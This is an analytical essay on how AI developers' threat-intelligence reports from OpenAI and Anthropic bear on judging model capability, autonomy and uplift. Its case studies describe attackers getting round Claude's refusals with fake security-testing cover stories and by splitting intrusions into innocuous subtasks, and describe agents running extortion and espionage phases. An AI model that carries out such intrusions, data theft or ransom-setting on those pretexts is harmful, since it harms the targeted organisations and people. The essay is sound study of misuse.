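# AI developers' threat-intelligence reports as evidence of what their models can do

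## What the reports are and why they bear on capability

In a threat-intelligence report, an AI developer describes misuse that it found on its own service and acted against. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published such reports since February 2024, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, since March 2025. The users they describe range from romance scammers to state intelligence services. Both companies write mainly for people who defend networks and platforms against such users. The cases are also evidence of how capable the models are, because they show what models did for users with their own goals, their own software and real targets, conditions that a laboratory test can only imitate.

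Two threat-intelligence reports from the autumn of 2025 show why it is hard to judge models' capabilities from such evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in October, says that the actors the company had banned were building AI into their existing workflows, and that it had found no evidence of its models supplying "novel offensive capabilities". Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, estimates that Claude carried out "approximately 80 to 90 percent of all tactical work" in a spying operation against roughly 30 organisations. These findings are compatible because OpenAI was assessing whether its models gave attackers new abilities, while Anthropic was estimating how much of the work its model did.

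### Terms

A handful of terms keep these questions apart, and one dull task, an income-tax return, illustrates all of them.

A *capability evaluation* is a test, usually before release, of what a model can do under set conditions. For example, a developer might ask the model to prepare tax returns for fifty invented households and count how many it completes without error. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, software and number of attempts used to get a model's best performance. A model that gets a return wrong from memory may get it right with the official guidance, a calculator and three tries. A *latent capability* is something a model can do with suitable elicitation, but which nobody has yet shown it doing. For example, a model might be able to prepare a return with income from two countries, but no one has ever given it both sets of forms.

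A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a plan, and passes work between model instances (separate running copies of the same model). For the tax return, the scaffold opens the bank statements, keeps a list of the forms still to do and sends the arithmetic to a second copy. An *agent* is a model run in a scaffold so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. An agent files the return, whereas a chatbot would explain how to file it. *Autonomy* is how much of the work, and how long a stretch of it, a model carries out without a human decision. A taxpayer who glances at the total and signs gives the model more autonomy than one who approves every line.

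The difference between a chatbot and an agent explains part of the contrast above. In the October 2025 case of a Russian-speaking malware developer, OpenAI found people asking ChatGPT for pieces of code, which they probably assembled and ran elsewhere. The model did not run any of the tools itself. The spies in Anthropic's case ran Claude Code, a coding agent that executes commands on a computer, inside their own scaffold. OpenAI's investigators were therefore much less likely to see a model run an attack, regardless of what OpenAI's models could do.

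*Uplift* is how much more an actor achieves with the model than without it, in speed, scale or depth. For someone preparing tax returns, speed means finishing one in an evening instead of a weekend, scale means doing the whole street's, and depth means getting through foreign-income rules that would have defeated them. The three dimensions come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which defines uplift in one sentence as both a boost in capability and the extra harm that an actor causes with AI. An actor may gain a lot of ability and hurt nobody, or gain little and still do great harm because the victim left a password in public view. A count of stolen records is therefore a poor measure of what the model added.

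### Why a test gives a lower bound

A model that completes a task in a capability evaluation can do that task, but a failure shows only that it failed with that prompt, scaffold and number of attempts. Testers can't tell from a poor score alone whether the model is weak or the elicitation was.

The number of attempts matters more than one might expect. Suppose a model succeeds at some hard task once in a hundred tries, and that the tries are independent of one another. The chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

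$$1-(1-0.01)^n$$

If each try with a model independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is just under 10 percent, so testers who try ten times will most likely record a failure. A criminal who uses the same model and prompt on 300 victims has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent. A model that misreads a system once will probably misread it again, so repetition raises the chance of success less than the formula suggests. But misusers also change the set-up. Anthropic labels the actors it investigates with GTG numbers, for "Generative Threat Group". It observed that the human operator behind GTG-20006, a Russian espionage actor, stepped in mainly to revise the reusable instructions that drove the model's workflows. Revising those instructions is elicitation, and the operator had live targets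 to test it on. These targets also provide feedback for correcting the model's mistakes with no extra effort, since a stolen password either opens the account or does not. Anyone can now download free attack frameworks that reproduce much of the same scaffolding. Among thousands of such users, someone may well find a combination that a test team with a few weeks and one scaffold missed.

Misusers also work under handicaps, since they have to get past refusals and risk losing their accounts, while testers can switch a model's safeguards off. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its models had consistently refused outright malicious requests, which left the actors asking for harmless-looking parts of what they wanted. A test result sets a lower bound on capability only for the tested task under the tested conditions. Breaking into a practice network with no defenders doesn't show that a model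 can break into a bank, and a success shows even less if the model saw the answers during training.

Anthropic uses both evaluations and real attacks as evidence. When it announced the espionage case, it said that its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months and that it had also been tracking real attacks. It had predicted that these capabilities would keep growing, but wrote that it was struck by how quickly they had done so at scale.

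### The two series

OpenAI published its first report, on state-affiliated actors, in February 2024, alongside one from Microsoft. A report on covert influence operations (campaigns to sway opinion by people who hide who they are) followed in May 2024, and an update on influence and cyber operations in October 2024. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 21 February 2025) described OpenAI as the first AI lab to publish such reports, and listed child exploitation, scams and spam alongside hacking and influence operations as abuses to prevent. OpenAI reused the title in June and October 2025 and on 25 February 2026. The June 2025 edition described people who used automated loops to write tailored résumés for remote jobs. By OpenAI's count, it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks by October 2025.

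In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026), OpenAI looked back on two years and concluded that misusers typically combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several AI models at different points in their work. The full text, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), lists scams, a case of "virtual targeting" and four influence operations. None of its cases has the plain cyber heading that three of the October 2025 cases had.

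OpenAI then published three shorter reports, each on a single theme. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (25 August 2026) covers one supposed expert institute. *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (8 October 2026) covers a Russian and an Iranian operation. All three concern persuasion and contain little about the limits of the models' technical abilities.

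Anthropic's series is shorter and focuses more on hacking. The first report came out in March 2025. That August, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described ten cases, which included a bot for romance scams and a criminal's use of Claude Code in a data-extortion campaign that potentially affected at least 17 organisations. The November 2025 report covered a single case, the espionage campaign. In June 2026 the company published a study of accounts it had banned. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), its next collection of cases came out on 10 September 2026 and covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

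A typical case names an actor, describes how the actor used the model, estimates the effect and lists what the developer did about it. OpenAI's October 2025 report sorts each hacking case under four headings: actor, behavior, completions (the text and code that the model returned) and impact. For the Russian-speaking malware developer, the actor entry is based on posts in a Telegram channel for criminals. The behavior and completions entries describe what the person asked for, what the model supplied and what it refused, and OpenAI admits that it could not verify anything that happened off its platform. Under impact, the company reports that it closed the accounts and shared *indicators of compromise* (addresses, domains and other traces that help others recognise an attack) with industry partners.

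By August 2026 OpenAI had changed the middle headings to "AI activity" and "non-AI activity". This helps readers judge capability because they can see which parts of an operation did not involve the model. Anthropic's longer hacking cases describe the attack phase by phase and usually end each phase with a line on the AI's role. The November 2025 report also compares the hours the model worked with the minutes the human operator spent reviewing that work.

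OpenAI rates the impact of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spread and what effect it had. The two Chinese clusters of June 2026 were in Category One, the lowest, and most of their posts drew little or no engagement. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the Russian operation of October 2026 reached Category Five, the second-highest level and a first for OpenAI's reports, on evidence that it had prompted politicians in several countries to comment in public. That operation also had local staff in Latin America, who interviewed experts and wrote studies without knowing, as far as OpenAI could tell, whom they worked for. The difference between the two ratings describes the campaigns and is hardly evidence about the models.

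The scope has widened since those first reports on state-affiliated actors and propaganda. The September 2026 report sorts its cases into seven harm areas: hacking, covert influence, surveillance, fraud, work on conventional weapons, misuse in biology, and distillation, which means secretly drawing out a model's capabilities to train a competing one. In distillation the developer is the victim, and the case mainly shows that competitors thought the model worth copying. Anthropic states that it chose "the most notable and novel threat activity" and not typical misuse. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because only some cases are detected, investigated and published. Apart from one distillation case, all the misuse involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The report therefore contains almost no evidence of what Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which carry additional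 safeguards, could do for the same users.

### Three claims that a case can support

People cite these cases to support three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the model can do a task, that people are using it for that task, and that they would not have succeeded without it.

One case is enough to show that a model can do something, provided that the developer's records show what the model did and someone has checked that the result was real. The case still counts if it is rare or if the attacker could have managed without help. If evaluators had never seen the model do it, the case makes a latent capability known.

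A single case is enough to prove that somebody did something. To say how common the activity is, readers need counts and must know how the developer found its cases and which ones it left out.

The claim about the difference the model made is the hardest to support, because it compares what happened with what the same actor would have done with a search engine, a hired programmer or another company's model. Investigators can't observe that alternative, so they can only infer it from evidence such as the actor's earlier work or the questions the actor had to ask.

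A case can be strong evidence for one claim and almost no evidence for another. The Chinese accounts that had ChatGPT write short comments about data centres and electricity prices show that people use models this way. But no one doubted that a model could write such comments, and they influenced hardly anyone. Anthropic's August 2025 case of North Korean operatives in fraudulent remote jobs also shows nothing new about capability, since 61 percent of their activity was front-end web development, which is routine work for a language model. Yet the investigators judged that these operatives seemed unable to do basic technical tasks, or write to colleagues professionally, without the model. If that is right, the model accounted for nearly all of their ability to do the jobs.

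By contrast, the espionage campaign of November 2025 is evidence that a model can carry out most of an intrusion, but a well-resourced state group might have got into the same networks with its own staff, more slowly. OpenAI's finding a month earlier concerned only one kind of difference a model can make, which is whether the actors had gained abilities they could not have got from public sources. Anthropic's percentage concerned how much of the work the model did, and a model could do nine tenths of an attack without giving a skilled attacker any new ability.

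## Establishing what the developer could see

A developer's evidence of misuse comes mainly from its own logs, which record what the user typed or uploaded, how the model responded and, for an agent, the commands it ran and their results. An agent's log therefore shows whether a stolen password worked. If a chatbot writes a login script and the user runs it elsewhere, the log contains the script but not the result. What a case can prove about a model depends on which logs the developer had and how someone came to read them.

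### From signal to publication

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company gets leads from its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. The detection tools include *classifiers*, programs that score prompts and answers for signs of harm and can flag or block an exchange. Human investigators then work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user was. The company bans the accounts, adjusts its safeguards and shares what it has learned.

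Anthropic opened the case it labels GTG-04001 after a tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner. A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, was using Claude to produce pro-Russian material for a local radio station. INPACT's reporting also confirmed the identities of the people involved, which is seldom possible from logs alone. OpenAI supplied the tip behind a case in Kenya, and in early 2025 it followed a lead from Meta to accounts that may have belonged to a Cambodian scam. When a case starts with a tip, the developer's own tools had probably missed the activity, or nobody had yet followed up on what they flagged.

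In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked every exchange tied to a request for help with a grant application for virus research, so Claude gave no help with it. But the application placed the work at a military research institute, which led Anthropic to investigate further. Investigators found a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Its developer had added a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. The blocked request is no evidence of what Claude could have contributed to the science, but the investigation produced some evidence of Claude's programming ability, because Claude had written much of the code that sent sensitive prompts to the other model.

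Investigators also have to decide which accounts belong together. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. About 70 news websites that looked independent shared a hosting deployment that led back to a single account. Language and working hours also help link accounts. OpenAI grouped one set of accounts partly because their users prompted in Chinese during business hours in mainland China. Investigators who miss a link see a long campaign as several small ones, and a false link leads them to credit a single actor with work that several people did.

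Attribution to a named organisation is often less certain. Anthropic has only low confidence that a contractor for Chinese state security ran one operation against Uyghurs in Syria. The best evidence is often what users disclose about themselves. A group of Iranian propagandists hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly named their own institutions in conversation. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a user in Cambodia gave his occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. OpenAI could not independently verify another user's claim to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department. A wrong attribution doesn't change the record of what the model did, but it can distort an estimate of uplift, which depends on what the actor could already do.

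After banning accounts, developers notify others. In a case involving suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, Anthropic contacted victims, authorities and industry partners. OpenAI found download addresses for unknown programs in code that suspected North Korean users were debugging. It submitted them to an online scanning service, and several security vendors now detect the programs. Sharing findings can also bring the developer more evidence. After OpenAI passed on its findings about a romance scam, Meta replied that the activity seemed to come from a newly established scam compound. But a ban usually cuts off evidence, because whatever the actor does next happens on another service or under another name. The operator of the virus-research platform, for example, was back on Claude within days.

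### Using models to read the logs

No team of people could read all of this. Anthropic investigated a network of scam dating apps on which Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. One person reading for 40 hours a week, at five seconds a message, would need about a year and a half to get through them.

Investigators therefore use models to summarise each session, label it and group it with similar ones, so that a person needs to open only the sessions that matter. In June 2025, OpenAI described AI as a "force multiplier" for its investigators and published ten cases from three months' work. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that espionage and extortion campaigns come to light only when classifiers can "zoom out" and look at many requests together. By default, staff cannot read conversations in the business data this policy covers. A small set of approved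 reviewers gets access through a controlled route, for example when an automated system has flagged something, so staff are unlikely to read a conversation that the software has not flagged.

If investigators report that Claude wrote a particular exploit, they can open the session and check. A finding about all or most sessions is only as reliable as the sample or automatic labels behind it. In the dating-app case, Anthropic found that Claude stayed in its false persona in effectively all the exchanges it sampled. This is strong evidence that the scheme worked on Claude, but it doesn't give an exact refusal rate for the 2.36 million messages. A model's summary of logs can also repeat as fact a user's boast or an agent's false report that an attack succeeded.

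### What the logs leave out

The largest gap in what developers can see is what happens after an output leaves the service. Anthropic writes of influence operations that its "visibility into these operations ends once it's live". Developers often learn of later events only by luck, because the user comes back. Anthropic learned that a rocket test in Yemen had apparently failed when the engineers returned to Claude within hours to ask why. OpenAI's model refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister, but the same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. Developers can see from their logs that a model wrote code that looks like it works or a persuasive message, but any claim about stolen money or persuaded voters needs evidence from somewhere else. A user's failure to return isn't evidence that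 the plan failed, since a user whose plan worked may have no reason to come back.

A developer also cannot see work done on other developers' models. In the dating-app scam, Claude held the conversations, a smaller model from another company suggested replies for hired humans to send, and an image model made the profile pictures. OpenAI found Chinese users debugging a surveillance tool whose code most often named a Llama model from Meta, which can run on the user's own machine. OpenAI could not see whether or where anyone had deployed the tool. When a developer estimates how much of an operation its model carried out, it is therefore estimating a share of the work it could see. Even when its logs contain a refusal, the user may have got the same help elsewhere.

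Resellers and stolen keys make it harder to tell who did what. An API key is a password-like string that lets a customer's software call a model, and whoever steals one can use the model at the customer's expense and under the customer's name. Anthropic tracked one hacktivist who worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, mixing his traffic with that of their owners. Investigators who miss some of the keys will underestimate how long such a campaign ran and how much the model did. Resellers create the opposite problem. One account that Anthropic examined was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. An investigator who took the account for one person would have credited that person with the activity of the whole group.

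Resale can even leave doubt about which model did the work. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap "Claude" access and secretly passed its customers to a different model. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and returned the answers as Kimi's. One of its users, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person and did not know that Claude was doing the analysis. An outside observer of that user's work would have credited Kimi with Claude's abilities. A criminal's statement that he used a certain model is therefore weak evidence unless that model's developer has matching logs.

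Finally, some business customers have *zero data retention*, meaning the developer does not keep their prompts and outputs. A classifier can still block a blatant request as it arrives, but the developer cannot later examine a hundred innocuous requests together. The cases missing from the reports are therefore likely to be long, many-step operations, which would reveal the most about autonomy. The virus-research platform used Claude under such an arrangement, and Anthropic could study the person who built it largely because he also used accounts that the arrangement did not cover.

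Anthropic narrowed this gap for its strongest models on 9 June 2026, when it began to require 30 days' retention for them on every platform. Banks, hospitals and law firms objected. Anthropic's *Covered Models* keeps 30 days as the default but offers eligible customers a temporary option of zero retention with the Fable models, for their own internal applications. This change came within three months, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, whose headline overstates it. Thirty days is also short for investigating an espionage campaign. If investigators discover one in its fourth month, they may have only the last month's records to work from, unless a classifier flagged something earlier.

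A developer can also fail to screen traffic it holds. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological and chemical classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Hired workers converse with models on these platforms, and about 50,000 people had access. The lack of alarms in that period is no evidence that nobody misused the platforms.

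### Which cases reach the reader

A case must pass four filters before anyone outside the company reads about it, and each has its own bias. Detection is more likely to catch careless users. Anthropic observes that openly stated malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor, because capable ones make their requests look legitimate. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention before Anthropic caught the activity. Detection also depends on where a company has built classifiers and which operations outsiders are watching, so new cases in an area may only mean that someone has started to look there.

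Investigators then choose which cases to pursue, and a military institute or a suspected intelligence service attracts more attention than a petty fraudster. They also need enough documentation to support the case. Agents are easier to document than chatbots because their logs contain results, so this requirement favours cases in which the model acted on its own. Finally, the developer chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse". Commercial interests may also influence this choice, since a dramatic case that ends in a ban advertises both a powerful model and a vigilant company.

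Suppose a service has 1,000 routine frauds and 10 long intrusions by agents. The developer detects half the frauds, investigates a tenth of those, can document half of what it investigates and publishes one in 25 of the documented cases, which leaves one published fraud. It detects four of the intrusions, investigates all four, documents three and publishes all three. Published intrusions then outnumber published frauds three to one, although frauds are a hundred times as common on the service. A reader would need to know the rate at every stage to work out the real totals from the published cases, and even the developer can't know the detection rate, because it can't count the cases it missed.

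Even larger counts include only activity that the developer detected. This applies to Anthropic's June 2026 study of 832 banned accounts and to its 30-day search, which found about 35 biological research efforts linked to adversarial state institutions, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Selective publication is much less of a problem for a claim that something is possible, because one verified case is enough to support it. But a company that looks for its most striking cases will also tend to pick ones in which its investigators overestimated what happened, since overestimates make cases more striking. The more surprising a published case is, the stronger its documentation needs to be.

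### Why the strongest models are missing

Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and the Mythos class, appear in only one of the September 2026 cases, which concerns distillation. The other cases involve Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards and is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos. None of the plausible explanations for their absence from the others requires them to be less capable than Opus.

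The most direct evidence is for stronger safeguards. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities to train its own model. Anthropic reports that its safeguards hampered the attempt until Zhipu gave up, and that Zhipu's staff moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model specifically because they thought those models were less protected. This appears to be the one exception among the cases. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes another mechanism, in which Fable's safeguards can block queries about hacking, biology or chemistry and route them to Opus 4.8. Someone who tries to misuse Fable may therefore get an answer from Opus, and investigators may record the case as misuse of Opus.

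Restricted access probably explains most of the absence of Mythos. Criminals want such models. A Russian-speaking actor whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen routes to a pre-release Claude model, and Anthropic says they all failed. But restricted access can't explain the absence of Fable, which anyone in a supported country has been able to buy since June.

Time lag explains some of the absence of Fable cases. Fable was available for less than three of the nine months that the September report covers. Anthropic published its account of the 2025 espionage campaign about two months after the first suspicious activity, so an intrusion that began on Fable in August would probably not have been published by 10 September. But the report does include a biological case in which Opus 5, a newer model than Fable 5, drafted a grant application in about an hour. Short investigations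 are delayed less than long ones, so lag alone would not keep out every Fable case.

Missed detection is harder to assess. The retention rule should have made misuse of Fable easier to see than misuse of older models, at least until Anthropic relaxed the rule. But anyone skilled enough to get past Fable's safeguards is probably also good at avoiding detection, and Anthropic says only that it "found" no malicious hacking activity on these models.

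Later reports should help separate these explanations. If the lag was the main reason, Fable cases will appear in the next collection. If the safeguards are working, Anthropic should be able to show many blocked attempts on Fable and more users who left for other models, as Zhipu did. If detection is failing, the first good evidence of Fable's misuse will probably come from a victim or another company.

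## Judging how much of the work the model did on its own

An agent's log contains evidence of how much a model did, and how long it worked, without a human decision. But the assessment depends heavily on what investigators choose to count, as two of Anthropic's cases from 2025 show.

### GTG-2002: an extortionist with a file of instructions

GTG-2002, the criminal behind the data-extortion campaign in Anthropic's August 2025 report, threatened to publish stolen data unless the victims paid. Anthropic says the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools installed. A file of standing instructions gave Claude Code the same background for every exchange, including preferred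 attack methods, rules for ranking targets and a cover story about authorised security tests.

Anthropic splits the attack into five phases, and Claude worked in all of them. It scanned thousands of the gateways employees use to log in remotely, and sorted the results by country and technology. Inside a network, it looked for the most important servers, collected passwords and advised the criminal on how to gain further access. It disguised malicious programs as ordinary software, and supplied new disguises when the first ones failed. It extracted personal, medical and financial records and organised them for sale or blackmail. Finally, it used the victims' finances to set the ransom, and wrote ransom notes that cited their financial figures and set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. It also drew up plans that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling the data or threatening the people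 named in it.

Anthropic treats the instruction file as a guide to the criminal's preferences that still left Claude to make "both tactical and strategic decisions". Claude chose how to get into a network, which data to take and how to frame the demands.

The ransom sums are the clearest example of a strategic decision, but Anthropic gives two different ranges for them. In its account of the extortion phase, it puts the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but in its summary of the case and its announcement, it says they sometimes exceeded $500,000. Perhaps the lower range covers only the notes left on victims' machines. Readers can't tell whether Claude proposed the highest sums or the criminal raised them. Anthropic also doesn't say whether anyone paid, so there is no evidence that Claude chose the sums well. The ransom notes printed with the case are simulations by Anthropic's investigators,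 so they can't show how good the real ones were.

Anthropic has described the human's part in this case in two ways that sound contradictory but can both be true. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November 2025, Anthropic wrote of the same operation that humans had "remained very much in the loop directing operations". Klein meant that the model worked in every phase, from the first scan to the ransom note, and it did so while a person kept telling it what to do, as the November report describes. Anthropic did not publish how many times the criminal intervened, so the interventions could have come every minute or every few hours.

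### GTG-1002: espionage with approval points

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by GTG-1002, a group it identifies with high confidence as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group built a scaffold around Claude Code that could attack many targets at once. It targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

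An orchestrator split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a system or testing a password, and gave them to separate Claude instances. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to work for a security firm and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Most of the attack tools were free, standard security programs. The scaffold connected them to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving models access to other software.

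Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | What Claude did | What the humans decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Starting the campaign | Very little, until the scaffold set it to work on several targets in parallel | Which organisations to attack, and what cover story to give Claude |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Catalogued each target's systems, studied how users logged in and looked for weak points, with a separate record for each target | What to do next, after reviewing the findings |
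| 3. Finding and testing vulnerabilities | Wrote attack code for the weak points, tested it and reported the results | Whether to use the attack code to break in |
| 4. Stealing credentials and moving through the network | Collected passwords and other credentials, and worked out which systems each one opened | Whether to use the stolen credentials, and whether to enter especially sensitive systems |
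| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by their value as intelligence | Which data to take out and keep |
| 6. Documentation | Kept files on systems, credentials and stolen data throughout, so that operators could resume or hand over the work | Apparently, whether to pass continuing access to other teams |

Two of Anthropic's staff have described a human review after reconnaissance. Klein said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that Claude returned a list of what it had found on a target and did not start penetration testing until a human had reviewed it. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, gave a similar account to Congress on 17 December 2025, in testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and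 Cloud Landscape* (2026). But in the worked example in Anthropic's own report, Claude goes from a first scan to tested attack code before anyone reviews its work. If this review happened on every target, Claude's longest stretch of work without a human was shorter than the example suggests.

Humans also gave approval only after Claude had acted against the target. In the same example, Claude tested its attack code on the target before a human approved using it to break in. In an example about a database, the human gave approval at the end, after Claude had created a hidden account for future access and downloaded the results. The operators still chose what to keep, but the victim had already lost control of the data.

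Anthropic put the number of human decisions at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", but it uses "campaign" both for the whole operation and for the attack on a single target. If it meant the attack on a single target here, people would have made at most 120 to 180 decisions across the 30 targets. The actual number would have been lower because most of the attacks failed, many of them presumably before reaching the later approvals.

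An approval point also doesn't show whether Claude could have continued without a human. Graham testified that the attack "fundamentally required a human operator at various decision points", which is true of the attack as the group designed it. But an intelligence service has reason to keep control even if the model could continue alone, because a careless intrusion can expose the whole operation. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone ran the scaffold without the approvals, so the autonomy it observed is a lower bound on what Claude could have sustained.

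### What "80 to 90 percent" counts

Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work in this campaign covers only tactical work, not the strategic decisions in the right-hand column of the table. The estimate probably also excludes building the scaffold, which Klein described to CyberScoop as the hardest part and "human intensive". Once the scaffold was built, an operator entered a target and clicked a button.

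The 80 to 90 percent figure describes different things in different accounts. The full report applies it to tactical work, but gives the human contribution as 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". According to the announcement, Claude performed 80 to 90 percent "of the campaign". Graham applied the figure to campaign tasks in his written testimony, and to work that had previously required humans in his spoken testimony. If the humans' choice of targets counts as part of the work, Claude's share of the whole campaign must be smaller than its share of the tactical work. At the hearing, Representative Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the two subcommittees, went further and said that such attacks now needed "little to no human interaction".

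Anthropic inferred the figure from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. It published no counting rule, so readers don't know what one unit of tactical work is, whether a failed attempt counts, or how an hour of scanning compares with writing a piece of attack code. Nobody outside the company can reproduce the number. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, complained that readers still did not know how often humans had intervened.

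At the peak Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (The announcement at first said thousands per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day.) At three requests a second, 5,000 requests take less than half an hour. No person works that fast, so software must have been issuing most of them. But the rate doesn't show whether the model did 60, 80 or 90 percent of the work. It also depends on how many copies of the model were running, since ten instances that each make one request every five seconds produce two requests a second. A simple script with no judgement can also send requests quickly.

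Anthropic also reports that far more data went into Claude than text came out, which suggests that Claude was sorting through stolen files and not writing explanations for a human reader. This helps show what kind of work Claude did, though again it gives no percentage.

Graham and Klein also expressed Claude's contribution as a number of people. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator, and Klein also put it at about ten people. Ten of eleven workers is 91 percent, just above Anthropic's range. But if one full-time operator supplied 20 percent of the labour, the total was five people's work, and Claude did the work of four. The team estimate therefore fits only the top of the range. Unlike the percentage, it is an estimate of how much labour the attack would have needed without the model, which can't be determined from logs.

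Counting the steps Anthropic lists for Claude and for the human in its own examples gives shares within its range, although the company doesn't say it used this method. The example about breaking in lists 14 activities for Claude and two for the human, so Claude's share is 88 percent. The database example lists nine steps against two, or 82 percent. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the result depends on how finely someone divides the work. Anthropic groups the 14 activities under five task headings, and counting those headings against the same two human steps gives Claude only 71 percent.

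### Clock time, actions and decisions

The same two examples include timings. Breaking in took Claude one to four hours and the human two to ten minutes. Extracting data from a database took Claude two to six hours and the human five to 20 minutes. If $h$ is the human's time and $m$ is the model's, and they work in turn, then

$$\text{human share of clock time}=\frac{h}{h+m}$$

Human review took about 1 to 14 percent of the total time in both examples. For the break-in, its share is smallest if the quickest review is paired with Claude's longest run (2 minutes out of 242, or 0.8 percent) and largest if the slowest review is paired with the shortest run (10 minutes out of 70, or 14 percent). For the database, the same pairings give 5 minutes out of 365 (1.4 percent) and 20 out of 140 (14 percent). If long runs needed long reviews and short runs needed short ones, the share was only about 3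 to 5 percent.

In the two examples, the human share of clock time is mostly below the 10 to 20 percent of effort that Anthropic attributes to humans. Either Anthropic's estimate includes human work that the examples leave out, or Anthropic was not measuring clock time.

Clock time is a poor measure of autonomy. If a faster model did the one-hour break-in in 30 minutes and the human still needed ten minutes, the human share would rise from 14 to 25 percent, and the better model would look less autonomous. The result also depends on whether preparation time is counted. If Claude worked for five hours on each of 30 targets and a human spent 15 minutes on each, the human share would be 5 percent. If the group had also spent 200 hours building the scaffold, including that time would raise the human share to 58 percent. The 200 hours is a hypothetical figure, because Anthropic doesn't say how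 long the scaffold took to build, but any estimate for the whole operation would have to include that work.

Counting actions instead provides a clear unit but gives the model a larger share, because a person can approve in one action work that took the model hundreds. Gambit Security, a research firm, counted actions when it analyzed an attack on nine Mexican government agencies. The attack lasted from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in a significant evolution in offensive capability*. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports the firm's findings that Claude Code ran about 75 percent of the remote commands, and that the attacker's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions.

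Those totals, unlike Anthropic's percentage, can be used to calculate how often the attacker prompted the model. The attacker wrote about one prompt for every five commands, or 32 prompts in an average session. These averages could hide a few long unattended runs, but the attacker appears to have worked closely with the tool. GTG-1002's operators seem to have left Claude alone for much longer. The two headline percentages, 75 and 80 to 90, are similar but describe very different working arrangements.

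A model's autonomy also depends on how important its decisions are. A taxpayer's signature on a return prepared by an agent is one action out of hundreds, but the agent can't file without it. GTG-1002's operators had similar control, since they picked every target and decided whether to break in and what to keep. By this measure, GTG-2002's Claude arguably had more autonomy because it chose the data and set the ransoms, even though a person directed it more closely. Anthropic called the espionage campaign an escalation because humans intervened less often and the attack was larger, but that doesn't imply that the model made more of the important decisions.

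By September 2026, Anthropic was describing a range of autonomy and no longer relying on a single percentage. At one end, actors used Claude as an engineering assistant that helped write their malware. In the middle, Claude executed commands on victims' networks while a human made each targeting decision. At the far end, groups of agents attacked several victims in parallel for hours or days with little supervision. One campaign can fall at more than one point on this range. The Russian spies of GTG-20006 made each targeting decision themselves, but scheduled jobs renewed their stolen access and copied victims' files with nobody involved.

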